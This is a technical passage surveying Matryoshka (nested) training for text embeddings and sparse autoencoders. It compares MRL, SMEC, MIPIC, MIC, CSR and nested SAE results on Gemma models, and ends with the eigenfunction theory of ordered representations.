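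For an embedding of 768 numbers, the error in similarity is 0.04 when 384 latents are kept, 0.12 with 64 and 0.25 with 16. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so an error of 0.04 will rarely reorder the search results much, but an error of 0.25 will disrupt their order badly. Real latents don't contribute equally. Takeshita and colleagues found that many of them, spread throughout the embedding, make results worse, so removing latents at random discards some harmful ones along with the useful ones.

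To find out what the nested losses add, one has to truncate two otherwise similar models, one trained with them and one without. Phung, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MIPIC*, provide figures for this. They report scores for BERT trained with SimCSE, an ordinary contrastive method, and for BERT trained with MRL, at seven sizes on 14 sets of tests. The tests cover classification, similarity between sentences and whether one sentence follows from another. Averaging the published scores gives:

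| Numbers kept | Ordinary training (SimCSE) | MRL | MIPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 61.5 |
| 64 | 61.5 | 65.7 | 68.4 |
| 256 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| 768 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 71.8 |

These averages mix different kinds of score, so they are only a rough guide, but MRL's advantage clearly shrinks as embeddings get longer. MRL adds about seven points with 16 numbers, four with 64 and just over one with 256. Kusupati and colleagues found the same pattern for images. At a third of full length, the ordinary model keeps 97% of its score without special training.

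PCA is the other obvious baseline. It needs only a sample of embeddings and one matrix multiplication for each new text. OpenAI's guide warns that reducing an embedding with PCA or SVD generally makes results worse, even if the reduction is only 10%, but it gives no supporting figures. In Kusupati and colleagues' tests on images, however, SVD slightly outperformed MRL from 256 latents upwards. The warning and the test results are compatible, because the loss from a reduction can be measurable but small.

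As a third alternative, LinkedIn trained a separate model for each size, with an extra layer that compresses the embedding. With 2,048 numbers, the better of two such designs lost 2.7% of the full model's recall, while the MRL prefix lost nothing. With 512 numbers, that design lost 1.0% and the MRL prefix lost 0.8% according to the paper, though the paper's own recall scores imply 0.4%. Oddly, the compressed models did better with fewer numbers, which differences between training runs may partly explain. The paper again omits the simplest comparison, which is to truncate the model that LinkedIn trained without nested losses.

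For moderate truncation, then, the main benefit of Matryoshka training is convenience, because the model's developer has already arranged the embedding to be shortened and the user doesn't need to fit anything.

### Remedies for weak short prefixes

Matryoshka training helps most at very short prefixes, but it can also fail there. In *The Matryoshka Hypencoder*, Alkawaas and MacAvaney (2026) applied it to an unusual search model that turns each query into a small neural network, which then scores the stored documents. Truncation makes this network narrower. At a width of 256 instead of 768, the network had a seventh of the parameters and scored documents about three times as fast on the main test collection, with no significant loss of search quality there. When they added widths of 32 and 64 to the training, the model failed to converge.

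*SMEC* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the gradients. Cosine similarity divides by the norms of the two vectors, and a prefix has a smaller norm than the full embedding. Changing one coordinate by the same amount therefore rotates a short prefix more than the full embedding. In the paper's analysis, the gradient from the loss at size d is proportional to 1/δ(d)², where δ(d) grows with d.

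For example, suppose the squared length is spread evenly over the latents, and training uses the full size, half and a quarter. The three losses then produce gradients in the ratio 1:2:4. Weights behind the first quarter of the latents receive all three, up to 7 units, while those behind the second quarter receive only 3. Zhang and colleagues found that under MRL, gradients varied several times as much as under their own method and training converged more slowly.

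SMEC adds a small trainable layer to an existing embedding model and makes three changes to MRL. It halves the embedding in steps, finishing and freezing each size before starting the next. Nested dropout's unit sweeping also froze finished parts, but it worked forwards from the first latent, whereas SMEC works down from the full size. SMEC also learns which latents to keep at each step instead of always keeping the first half. Finally, it stores embeddings from earlier training batches to find more pairs that are hard to tell apart.

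SMEC raised the average score of 64-number embeddings on eight BEIR search tests from 0.373 to 0.405. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top. Each of the three changes gained less than 0.01 when used alone, so they evidently work better together. SMEC also helped longer prefixes, raising the score with 512 numbers from 0.521 to 0.546.

Whether the paper's claim of "lossless" compression holds depends on the baseline. SMEC trains its extra layer on labelled examples from the same kind of search, which improves the embedding at every size. On Quora, a test of finding duplicate questions, SMEC scored 0.794 with 128 numbers, above the original embedding's 0.775 but 0.071 below SMEC's own full-size score of 0.865. The full-size score is the fairer baseline because it also includes the gain from training.

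Zhang and colleagues also tested whether important latents come first. They removed one latent at a time from LLM2Vec, an embedding model without Matryoshka training, and measured how much the similarities changed. The first 256 of 3,072 latents included 17% of the 256 most important ones, while the paper's learned selection found 84%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that importance is not strongly connected with position, but chance would give only 8%, so important latents do tend slightly to come early.

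MIPIC starts from a different diagnosis, that MRL checks only whether each prefix performs the task and leaves open how the network should arrange information inside it. It adds two kinds of guidance:

- The full representation teaches the truncated one. For each word in a text, the network computes a list of numbers, and MIPIC trains the truncated lists to preserve the same pattern of similarities between the most important words.
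- Early layers learn to prepare short prefixes. At several depths in the network, a small prefix has to predict the larger prefix at a later layer.

With embeddings cut to 16 numbers, MIPIC scored nearly five points higher than MRL on average. The benefits of its two additions largely overlap. On one set of sentence-similarity tests, MRL scored 55.1, MIPIC with only one of the additions scored at least 60.1, and full MIPIC scored 62.1. Training took about 2.6 times as long as with MRL, but the finished model runs at the same speed as an ordinary one.

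Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *MIC*, blame redundancy instead. If the later latents repeat what is already in the prefix, the embedding wastes capacity. MIC therefore penalises correlation between the two parts. Let C_uv be the correlation between latent u in the prefix, which has d latents, and latent v among the remaining r. The penalty is

$$\frac{1}{d\,r}\sum_{u,v}\max\big(0,\ |C_{uv}|-\tau\big)^2$$

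where τ is a tolerance. If τ were 0.2, a correlation of 0.1 would cost nothing and one of 0.5 would contribute 0.09 to the sum. A second term stops the network from avoiding the penalty by making latents nearly constant. Other terms spread the embeddings evenly over all directions and equalise the variances of the latents within each prefix.

MIC's penalties push the latents to be uncorrelated, as in PCA, but also even out their variances within each prefix. PCA relies on differences in variance to tell components apart. A prefix can therefore become more useful for search while its individual latents become less identifiable.

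On the same 14 sets of tests, BERT with MIC averages 61.4 with 16 numbers, almost exactly the same as with MIPIC. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two papers share many of their baseline scores. For example, the BERT scores for MRL on Banking77, a test of sorting customers' banking questions, are identical at all seven sizes. Other scores differ between the papers. On a collection of tweets, MRL with 64 numbers scores 65.7 in the MIPIC paper and 58.4 in the MIC paper. That difference is larger than most of the improvements at that size, so it is too early to say which method is better or to treat either diagnosis as established.

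### Sparse codes instead of short prefixes

All these remedies still represent every text with the same few latents. *Beyond Matryoshka* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the short prefix with a sparse code. Its method, contrastive sparse representation (CSR), trains a sparse autoencoder on the output of a frozen embedding model. The loss combines a reconstruction term with a contrastive term that helps the code preserve the distinctions that matter for search.

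The advantage of a sparse code with 32 active latents out of 8,192 is that it can pick the directions that suit each text, whereas a prefix of 32 numbers describes every text along the same 32 directions. There are about 2²⁹⁸ ways to choose 32 latents from 8,192, so the choice can hold up to 298 bits of information in addition to the 32 values.

Those positions also take up space. A position among 8,192 fits into two bytes, so 32 active latents with four-byte values need 192 bytes, compared with 128 bytes for a prefix of 32. Ten million codes take 1.9 GB instead of 1.3 GB. Comparing at equal numbers of active latents therefore slightly favors sparse codes. For equal storage, 32 active latents should be compared with a prefix of 48.

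Search can be much faster in principle, because a latent affects the similarity only if it is active in both the query and the document. For each latent, the system can keep a list of the documents that activate it, and then look up only the lists for the query's 32 active latents. If all latents are active equally often, each list covers about 39,000 of ten million documents, and the search takes 1.25 million multiplications, compared with 320 million for comparing 32-dimensional dense prefixes with every document. In practice, the actual speedup is smaller because some latents are much more common than others and processors handle dense vectors more efficiently.

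Wen and colleagues report that CSR beat MRL in accuracy and retrieval speed on images, text and combinations of the two, often by a wide margin, and took a fraction of the training time. CSR is faster to train partly because it trains only a small autoencoder on existing embeddings, while MRL usually adjusts the whole embedding model. This also makes CSR practical for someone who can't retrain the original model.

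CSR's latents have no fixed order of importance. CSR shortens a code by keeping the latents with the largest values, which differ from text to text. The first 32 latents of the dictionary have no special role, as in any plain sparse autoencoder.

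## Nested sparse dictionaries, from December 2024

The latents of a plain sparse autoencoder have no order, but applying the reconstruction loss to several prefixes of the dictionary can give them one. Two groups tried this independently in December 2024. Nabeshima (2024), in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tested it on a small model trained on children's stories. Soon afterwards, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda published similar work under the same name, using Gemma-2-2B, a much larger Google model. Bussmann, Nabeshima and Nanda then wrote a joint paper with Adam Karvonen, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2025. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, also report arriving at the method independently.

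Nabeshima's post cites both nested dropout (2014) and Matryoshka representation learning (MRL, 2022). Nabeshima also asks whether nested dropout's trick of adjusting the weight penalty separately for each latent could be used to set each latent's sparsity. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda credit only MRL, as does the joint paper. The name comes from MRL, which also gets most of the credit, although the loss is at least as close to that of nested dropout.

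### The objective and its ancestors

Let 𝓜 be the set of prefix sizes, fᵢ(x) the activation of latent i and dᵢ its atom. Bussmann and colleagues minimise

$$L(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\|x-b^{\text{dec}}-\sum_{i\le m}f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|^2+\alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term, a standard addition, revives latents that have stopped activating. If 𝓜 contains only the full size, the loss is that of an ordinary SAE.

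The joint paper covers two versions, one with randomly drawn prefixes and one with fixed prefixes. The table compares Nabeshima's random version and the fixed version used for the main Gemma experiments with the older methods:

| | Nested dropout | MRL | Random prefixes | Fixed prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on each prefix | Squared error | Classification or matching | Squared error | Squared error |
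| Prefixes per training step | One per example | All chosen sizes | Ten per batch | All five sizes |
| Full size in every step | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output weights | Shared decoder | Separate, or shared in MRL-E | Shared decoder | Shared decoder |
| Sparsity | None | None | Penalty in each prefix's loss | One limit, before truncation |

The squared error and the shared decoder match those in nested dropout. MRL-E, the variant of MRL with a single classifier, shares its output weights in the same way.

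The random version draws prefix lengths from a truncated Pareto distribution, which favours short prefixes. One of the ten prefixes is always the whole dictionary, so late latents keep training without the unit sweeping that nested dropout needed. Nabeshima also tried 100 prefixes per batch and found that the latents looked similar at a quick glance. The first version sorted the latents after every batch by how much they contributed to the reconstruction. Nabeshima later found that training without sorting gave slightly better reconstructions at the same sparsity, and was no longer confident that sorting helped.

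The fixed version uses prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, with equal weights, much as MRL uses a few widely spaced sizes. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five losses, and the last 34,816, more than half the dictionary, contribute to only one. As in MRL, the loss does not order the latents between one size and the next.

### One sparsity limit for the whole dictionary

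The Gemma experiments limit how many latents can be active, which neither of the older methods does. They use BatchTopK, which sets the average number of active latents per token across a batch. With 2,048 tokens in a batch and an average of 40 active latents per token, it keeps the 81,920 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss cuts the code into prefixes after this selection. Once training is over, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so the activations of early latents no longer depend on later ones.

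No prefix has a sparsity limit of its own, so training decides how the active latents are shared out. In a separate experiment with 36,864 latents and an average of 32 active, Bussmann and colleagues found that most of them were near the front:

| Latents kept | Share of the dictionary | Average number active |
|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 1/16 | 22 |
| 4,608 | 1/8 | 25 |
| 9,216 | 1/4 | 27 |
| 18,432 | 1/2 | 29 |
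| 36,864 | All | 32 |

The first sixteenth of the dictionary accounts for about two thirds of the active latents, and the last half for about a tenth. On average, a latent in the first sixteenth is active roughly 60 times as often as one in the last half.

This complicates the comparison with PCA. PCA uses every component for every input, so "the best m components" has a clear meaning. The best sparse dictionary of m atoms, however, also depends on how many of them may be active at once. Even if nested optima existed for sparse dictionaries, a prefix could be optimal only for the number of active latents it happened to receive. The conference version by Bussmann and colleagues lists setting this number separately for each group as an open direction.

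Not every version uses a single sparsity limit. Nabeshima's loss adds up complete SAE losses, each with its own sparsity penalty, as does the joint paper's experiment on artificial data. The loss therefore penalizes an early latent for every prefix that includes it. Peter and Søgaard apply the sparsity constraint only to the full code, as in the Gemma experiments.

### Keeping general latents whole

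The 2014 and 2022 methods ordered latents so that people could store or compute less. Matryoshka SAEs usually run at full size, and their ordering is meant to stop specific latents from absorbing parts of general ones.

The earlier example, in which the activation for "Mary" is p and the activation for "Lily" is p + c, shows how this works. Suppose the loss applies to a prefix of one latent as well as to the full dictionary. "Mary" costs the same with either of the two dictionaries, but "Lily" does not:

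| Cost of "Lily" | Atoms p and c | Atoms p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error with the first latent only | 1 | 2 |
| Error with both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the latents | 2 | 1.4 |

An ordinary SAE's loss leaves out the first row, so any sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary. With the first row included, and one penalty on the full code, the first dictionary has the lower total as long as the penalty's weight is below about 1.7. (The best first atom would actually lean slightly from p towards c, a distortion called feature hedging.)

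Nabeshima first tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial data in which "child" features appear only with their "parent". In an ordinary SAE, the parent latents failed to activate in some cases where a child feature was present. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true pattern in most runs, although a latent sometimes got stuck in a wrong state.

The next test used dictionaries of 25,000 latents for the model trained on children's stories. Nabeshima looked for the latent that best matched the "female words" latent from a dictionary of only 300. The best match in the Matryoshka SAE had a correlation of 0.98, while the closest latent in an ordinary SAE of the same size was active only on variants of "she". The Matryoshka SAE also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", so it had gained the specific concepts without losing the general one. It preserved the latents of the smaller dictionaries better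 than the ordinary SAE did at most places in the model, but not at the input to the first layer or the output of the first attention block.

The larger model has similar hierarchies. In one example from the joint paper, a latent for sports team names activates on any mention of a team, and more specific latents activate on team rankings and on news headlines about teams.

However, a prefix loss favors whatever reduces the error most, which may not be the more general concept. A reader of Nabeshima's post gave an example in which a parent feature is present in 30% of inputs with strength 2, and its child in 15% with strength 10. Leaving out the parent adds 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the average squared error, while leaving out the child adds 0.15 × 10² = 15. The child would probably come first and absorb the parent, as in an ordinary SAE. The reader thought this might never happen in real language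 models.

Nabeshima also pointed out that absorption could persist if a parent latent and its child end up next to each other, because a random cut-off seldom falls between them. With fixed prefixes, the same applies to any parent and child in the same block, because every loss includes both or neither.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

For the main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of text. They compared them with six other kinds of SAE. The closest comparison is with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, which has the same sparsity rule but no prefix losses. With an average of 40 active latents, the results were:

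| | Matryoshka | Ordinary BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed for a first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Training time | About 1.5 | 1 |

The absorption test uses concepts such as "starts with E", for which the right answer is known. A simple classifier first finds the direction that represents the letter in the model's activations. The test then finds the latent that best tracks the letter and counts how often this latent fails to activate fully while another latent makes up for it. In the ordinary SAE, this happened for about half the tokens.

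Nabeshima points out that some loss of reconstruction quality is unavoidable because absorption makes codes sparser. In Nabeshima's experiments, Matryoshka SAEs often reconstructed about as well as ordinary SAEs 0.4 times their size.

The lost variance also seems to have little effect on the language model's predictions. When Bussmann and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions worsened about as much with either kind of SAE, at least when many latents were active. Matryoshka SAEs were clearly better at isolating a concept, so removing its latents affected other concepts less. In automated tests, their latents were about as easy to explain as those of the ordinary SAE. Across dictionaries of 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, almost all the Matryoshka SAEs' scores stayed stable or improved with size, while other SAEs' scores often got worse.

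The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption is strong, but it comes mostly from first-letter tasks on a single language model. On small models trained only to play chess or Othello, where researchers know which features to look for, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage, and they did somewhat worse when many latents were active.

### Weights, sizes and gradients

Bussmann and colleagues found that the weights on the prefix losses matter in a sparse dictionary, unlike in PCA. In one test, they weighted each loss by the number of latents that its prefix added. For the five standard sizes, this gives the first loss about 3% of the total weight and the last more than half. With these weights, the reconstructions damaged the model's predictions less, but absorption got worse.

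Changing the number of sizes had a similar effect. Using three sizes instead of five harmed the predictions less but increased absorption. Ten sizes reduced absorption slightly but made the predictions and the automated explanation scores significantly worse. Randomly drawn sizes did about as well as fixed ones or slightly worse, so the main experiments used fixed sizes. These tests used 200 million tokens, less than half as many as the main experiments, so some of the differences might shrink with longer training.

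In a further test, the later losses could not change earlier latents. Each block of latents then learned only from what the earlier blocks had not reconstructed, much like the units in Sanger's 1989 rule. This reduced absorption when few latents were active, but it worsened the reconstructions and the results of some concept tests.

*A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* describes a later public release that also lets the later losses influence early latents. In experiments on artificial data, its developers found that absorption and hedging distort the encoder in opposite directions, so some pressure towards absorption can offset the hedging. If this also holds in real models, the early latents are good partly because these two errors cancel, not because each prefix is the best dictionary of its size.

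### Truncating a nested dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE can still be truncated, although that is no longer its main purpose. Bussmann and colleagues compared the five prefixes of their 36,864-latent dictionary with five ordinary SAEs, each trained separately with the same size and average number of active latents as the matching prefix. The separate SAEs explained more variance. Measured by the language model's predictions, the gap narrowed as the prefix grew.

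This is a weaker result than MRL's, whose prefixes performed about as well as separately trained networks. A nested dictionary is convenient for anyone who needs several sizes, but it doesn't give the best dictionary at each size.

The nested dictionary may not save much training time. The five separate dictionaries have 71,424 latents in total, so if training time is proportional to the number of latents, training all five takes about 1.9 times as long as training the largest alone, compared with about 1.5 times for the nested dictionary. The saving in storage is larger, since the nested dictionary has about half as many latents as the five combined.

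### Ranking an ordinary dictionary instead

Peter and Søgaard kept the original aim of saving computation, because using half the latents halves the encoder's work. They tested whether this requires nested training. As an alternative, they took an ordinary SAE, ranked its latents by mean squared activation, and kept the first m.

Ranking the features of an ordinary SAE has a better chance of matching nested training than ranking had of matching nested dropout in 2014, because sparsity already prevents free rotation and the SAE mainly lacks an order.

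Ranking also works well because a few latents account for most of the squared activation. Peter and Søgaard found that mean squared activation falls roughly as a power of the rank over the middle of the ranking, with exponents between −1.03 and −1.27. If an exponent of −1.1 held for all 65,536 latents, the first quarter would account for about 93% of the total squared activation. The actual values fall even faster at the end of the ranking.

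They trained both kinds of SAE on the second layer of Gemma-2-2B, with nested sizes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536. When they shortened a dictionary, they reduced the number of active latents in proportion, for example from 256 to 64 for a quarter of the dictionary. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the activations better than the ranked SAE at every length. At full size, it was very close to an ordinary SAE. Each training step took about 1.25 times as long.

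Ranking the latents of the Matryoshka SAE improved its shortened versions further. This is direct evidence that training with a few fixed sizes leaves the latents within each block out of order, as the loss implies. Peter and Søgaard expected ranking to help much less when training uses more sizes.

Both methods made shortened dictionaries about as good as SAEs trained separately at the same size, and sometimes better, but the joint paper found that separate SAEs explained more variance. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. Peter and Søgaard trained on 50 million tokens, a tenth as many as in the joint paper's main experiments, and their smallest nested dictionary was a quarter the size of the full one, compared with a sixteenth in the joint paper. Heavier truncation was also less successful in their own results, where the first 16,384 latents of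 a ranked 32,768-latent SAE did better than the first 16,384 of either 65,536-latent SAE. Peter and Søgaard suggest that a larger dictionary splits general concepts among more latents, so any given number of latents covers less.

The ordinary SAE did better on interpretability. Peter and Søgaard had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then predict its activations from the explanation. The predictions were less accurate for the Matryoshka SAE than for the ordinary one, though about as accurate as for SAEs that Google had released. Within the Matryoshka SAE, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.74 at the innermost size and 0.57 at the outermost. The ordinary SAE also did slightly better on a second test, in which the model had to spot wrongly highlighted words.

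Peter and Søgaard did not measure absorption, so this does not contradict the finding that nesting reduces it. A latent that responds only to "Lily" is easy to explain and predict, even if it exists because of absorption. Tests of this kind may therefore favour the narrow latents that Matryoshka training is meant to avoid. But the joint paper used a similar test and found no real difference between the two kinds of SAE, so the lower scores may have another cause, such as the shorter training.

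In a final experiment, Peter and Søgaard replaced the fixed sizes with a length drawn uniformly at each step, and noted the similarity to nested dropout. Random lengths improved the reconstructions and concentrated most of the average squared activation in the first latents, whereas fixed sizes had produced a plateau for each block. The joint paper found no such benefit from random lengths, but it drew several lengths per batch from a different distribution and judged them mainly by tests of concepts.

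### Nested training in released dictionaries

Few researchers train their own dictionaries for large models, so the public collections largely determine which kind people use. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public collection to use nested training, which Google DeepMind released. The collection covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of up to about a million latents. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team used "a version of Matryoshka loss" because it is known to reduce absorption. Nanda is an author of both *Gemma Scope 2* and the joint paper.

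Google DeepMind still released each width as a separate SAE, so users who want a smaller dictionary don't have to truncate a larger one. The developers did use prefixes to build dictionaries that cover several layers at once. Training these from scratch takes a lot of compute, so McDougall and colleagues started from the first latents of each single-layer SAE. The early latents of different layers often represented more or less the same concept, so the researchers began with the earliest layer and, for every latent they chose, excluded the most similar latents in later layers. The atoms stayed fairly close to their starting values during training, which suggests that the selected latents were a good starting point.

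Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* product page says that Matryoshka training helps SAEs "detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws", but the technical paper lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting, in which a general concept breaks up into several narrower latents as the dictionary grows. In the joint paper's first-letter test, they had one latent per letter instead of three, which suggests that they do help, but the test covers only one kind of concept.

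The dictionaries in *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* make more use of the order itself. They cover Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-1B, and each has nested sizes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The developers chose two very small sizes to make it easier to see which concepts a dictionary learns first. In a dictionary from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, one of the first 128 latents responds, very noisily, to prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. An ordinary SAE would probably split such a common grammatical category because it occurs with so many narrower concepts.

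Other collections offer different sizes without truncation. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for Alibaba's Qwen models, provides dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 latents for the same model as separate downloads. The smaller has 50 active latents and the larger has 100.

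## Which order Matryoshka training imposes: theory of 2025 and 2026

Matryoshka training moves useful information towards the front of an embedding, but Kusupati and colleagues left open what each latent represents. Later theory partly answers this. *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition under which nested training recovers individual components in order, even with a deep encoder. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*, a May 2026 workshop paper by Arghamitra Talukder, Philippe Chlenski and Itsik Pe'er, compares a loss at every prefix length with a loss at a few spaced lengths, and shows how the order depends on the loss.

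### PCA for pairs

An embedding model usually learns from pairs, such as a photograph and its caption or two random crops of one photograph. Varıcı and colleagues call one member of the pair the input and the other its context. They describe the pairing with a function called the contextual kernel:

$$k(x,a)=\frac{P(x,a)}{P(x)\,P(a)}$$

This is how many times more often x and a occur together than they would if inputs and contexts paired up at random.

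For example, suppose that every crop shows one of four things, all equally common. The table gives the probability of what a second crop from the same photograph shows:

| First crop | Tabby cat | Siamese cat | Car | Van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Siamese cat | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Car | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Van | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Dividing these by 1/4, the overall frequency of each thing, gives the kernel. It is 2.4 for two tabbies, 0.8 for a tabby and a Siamese, and 0.4 for a tabby and a car.

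The counterparts of principal directions here are eigenfunctions. Each one assigns a number to every crop, chosen so that the number for one crop predicts the number for its partner as well as possible. The eigenvalue is the correlation between the two numbers. The first eigenfunction gives every crop the same number and carries no information. The others are:

| Eigenfunction | Tabby | Siamese | Car | Van | Eigenvalue |
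|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or vehicle | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Which cat | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Which vehicle | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0.2 |

The kernel equals 1 plus the sum of each eigenvalue times its eigenfunction's values on the two crops. For two tabbies, this is 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.4. Erhard Schmidt proved in 1907, before the Eckart–Young theorem for matrices, that keeping only the first few eigenfunctions gives the best approximation of that size. The best approximations of different sizes are therefore nested, as in PCA.

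Some contrastive losses turn out to be approximations of this kernel. The spectral contrastive loss, for an embedding Ψ, is equivalent to

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(a)\cdot\Psi(a^{+})\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\Psi(a)\cdot\Psi(a^{-}))^2\big]$$

where a⁺ is the partner of crop a and a⁻ is an unrelated crop. Apart from a constant, this is the squared error between the kernel and the inner product of the two embeddings. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every inner product unchanged, so training finds the space spanned by the leading eigenfunctions but may return any rotated mixture of them. A linear autoencoder has the same problem, but here the encoder can be a deep network.

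The example also suggests why nested embeddings tend to run from coarse to fine. In *Peeling the Matryoshka*, the models whose prefixes followed a taxonomy were trained only to retrieve matching texts, not on the taxonomy itself. That would make sense if matching texts agree on broad topics more reliably than on narrow ones. But the order depends on how reliable each distinction is, so a narrow one can come first. If no photograph showed both kinds of cat, but 30% of crops were paired across the cat-vehicle divide, "which cat" would have an eigenvalue of 0.7 and "cat or vehicle" 0.4.

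### When nesting recovers individual components

Varıcı and colleagues state two requirements for a training problem that one can pose at every size m:

1. Every best solution with m functions spans the first m eigenfunctions.
2. Adding one function can turn any best solution of size m − 1 into a best solution of size m, and every function that does so is orthogonal to the earlier ones. (Two functions are orthogonal if their product averages to zero over the data.)

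If both hold, minimising any positively weighted sum of the losses at all sizes recovers the eigenfunctions in order, up to scale. As before, the eigenvalues must be distinct.

As with nested dropout, any minimiser of the sum must minimise every term. To minimise the first term, the first function must be a multiple of the first eigenfunction. To minimise the second, the first two functions must span the same space as the first two eigenfunctions. Since the second function must also be orthogonal to the first, it must be a multiple of the second eigenfunction. The same argument applies to each later function. Ryu and colleagues' theorem on operators is a special case.

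The second requirement is stricter. For example, suppose we represent the points 0 and 10 by one location and then by two. The best single location is 5, but the best pair is 0 and 10, which does not include 5, so the requirement fails.

Researchers disagree about how far such results extend beyond linear networks. *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* (2026) also derives ordered PCA from a loss over prefixes, and treats this as a starting point for nonlinear versions. *PCAE* (2026) states that schemes that recover PCA exactly "do not extend to non-linear autoencoders", because one can no longer attribute the remaining variance to perpendicular directions in the input.

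The location of the nonlinearity helps reconcile the two positions. In the contrastive problem, the encoder can be arbitrarily nonlinear, but each latent adds a simple product to the predicted kernel, and the kernel being predicted doesn't depend on the network. Subtracting one prefix from the next therefore still isolates a single latent's contribution. In a deep autoencoder, the decoder combines the latents nonlinearly, so they have no separate contributions to isolate.

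Varıcı and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial kernels with known eigenfunctions. They measured the average squared error of the learned functions, which is 0 for an exact match and 2 for an unrelated function of the same size. In one setting with four functions, applying the contrastive loss at every prefix gave an error of 0.08. The same loss without nesting, followed by a reordering step, gave 0.22. With a second loss that also meets the requirements, the two approaches gave similar errors (0.14 and 0.12).

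The paper also states that MRL "effectively extracts the ordered eigenfunctions". This goes further than the theorem, because standard MRL applies its loss at only a few sizes, usually uses a different loss, and rescales each prefix to unit length.

### Reordering an ordinary model afterwards

If ordinary training already finds the right space, one could rotate the latents into order after training. Varıcı and colleagues do this with the Rayleigh–Ritz method, a classical technique for computing eigenvectors. They build a matrix whose entries are the average products of each latent on one crop with each latent on the partner crop. The eigenvectors of this matrix give the rotation, and its eigenvalues give the order.

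Suppose that training has mixed "cat or vehicle" and "which cat" by a rotation of 45°. The matrix is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.1\\-0.1&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are the original 0.6 and 0.4, and its eigenvectors undo the rotation. The shortcut that works for linear autoencoders but not for deep ones therefore also works for deep embedding models, provided they have learned the right space.

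This led Varıcı and colleagues to suggest that reordering a single ordinary model might make MRL unnecessary. They tested it with ResNet-18, a small image network, on two datasets with ten classes each. They trained models with 512 latents using two losses. One was the spectral contrastive loss, with embeddings scaled to length one. The other was VICReg, which pulls the embeddings of partner crops together and uses penalties to keep the latents varied and uncorrelated. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

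| Latents | VICReg, reordered | VICReg, nested | VICReg, separate models | Contrastive, reordered | Contrastive, nested | Contrastive, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 72.5 | 49.1 | 82.1 | 71.3 |
| 16 | 89.2 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 79.4 | 88.6 | 87.9 |
| 64 | 89.9 | 88.8 | 88.7 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| 512 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 84.8 |

The results with VICReg mostly support the suggestion: reordering scores three points lower than nested training at 4 latents and slightly higher from 8 latents upwards. With the contrastive loss, reordering does much worse at short lengths and is 33 points behind at 4 latents. The nested model is four points better even at full length, so part of that gap has nothing to do with truncation, but most of it remains unexplained.

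Varıcı and colleagues suspect that the scaling to length one is the cause. It makes the eigenvalues fall more slowly, so many latents matter about equally, and the theory no longer applies. This can't be the whole explanation, because the contrastive models for CIFAR-10 used the same scaling, yet reordering was only two percentage points behind nested training at 4 latents (75.6% against 77.6%).

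For the contrastive loss, reordering amounts to PCA on the embeddings without subtracting the mean. SVD, a very similar method, was far behind MRL at 8 latents in Kusupati and colleagues' test with 1,000 classes, which is much harder for a short embedding than a test with ten. Varıcı and colleagues recommend reordering for VICReg and nested training for the contrastive loss. Most commercial text-embedding models use contrastive losses and unit-norm embeddings, so their results give little reason to abandon MRL for those models.

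The nested image models used only the experiment's sizes, which were powers of two from 4 upwards. The theorem requires a loss at every size, so it doesn't guarantee that these models recovered individual eigenfunctions.

### A loss at every length, or only at 2, 4 and 8

Talukder and colleagues prove that full-prefix training of a linear autoencoder recovers PCA. The result isn't new, because with equal weights the loss is the one Oftadeh and colleagues analysed in 2020. The proof by Talukder and colleagues also requires more than necessary. It shows that each prefix of the decoder spans the right subspace, then adds the condition of orthonormal decoder columns to recover the individual components. The subtraction argument for nested dropout shows that a shared decoder is enough.

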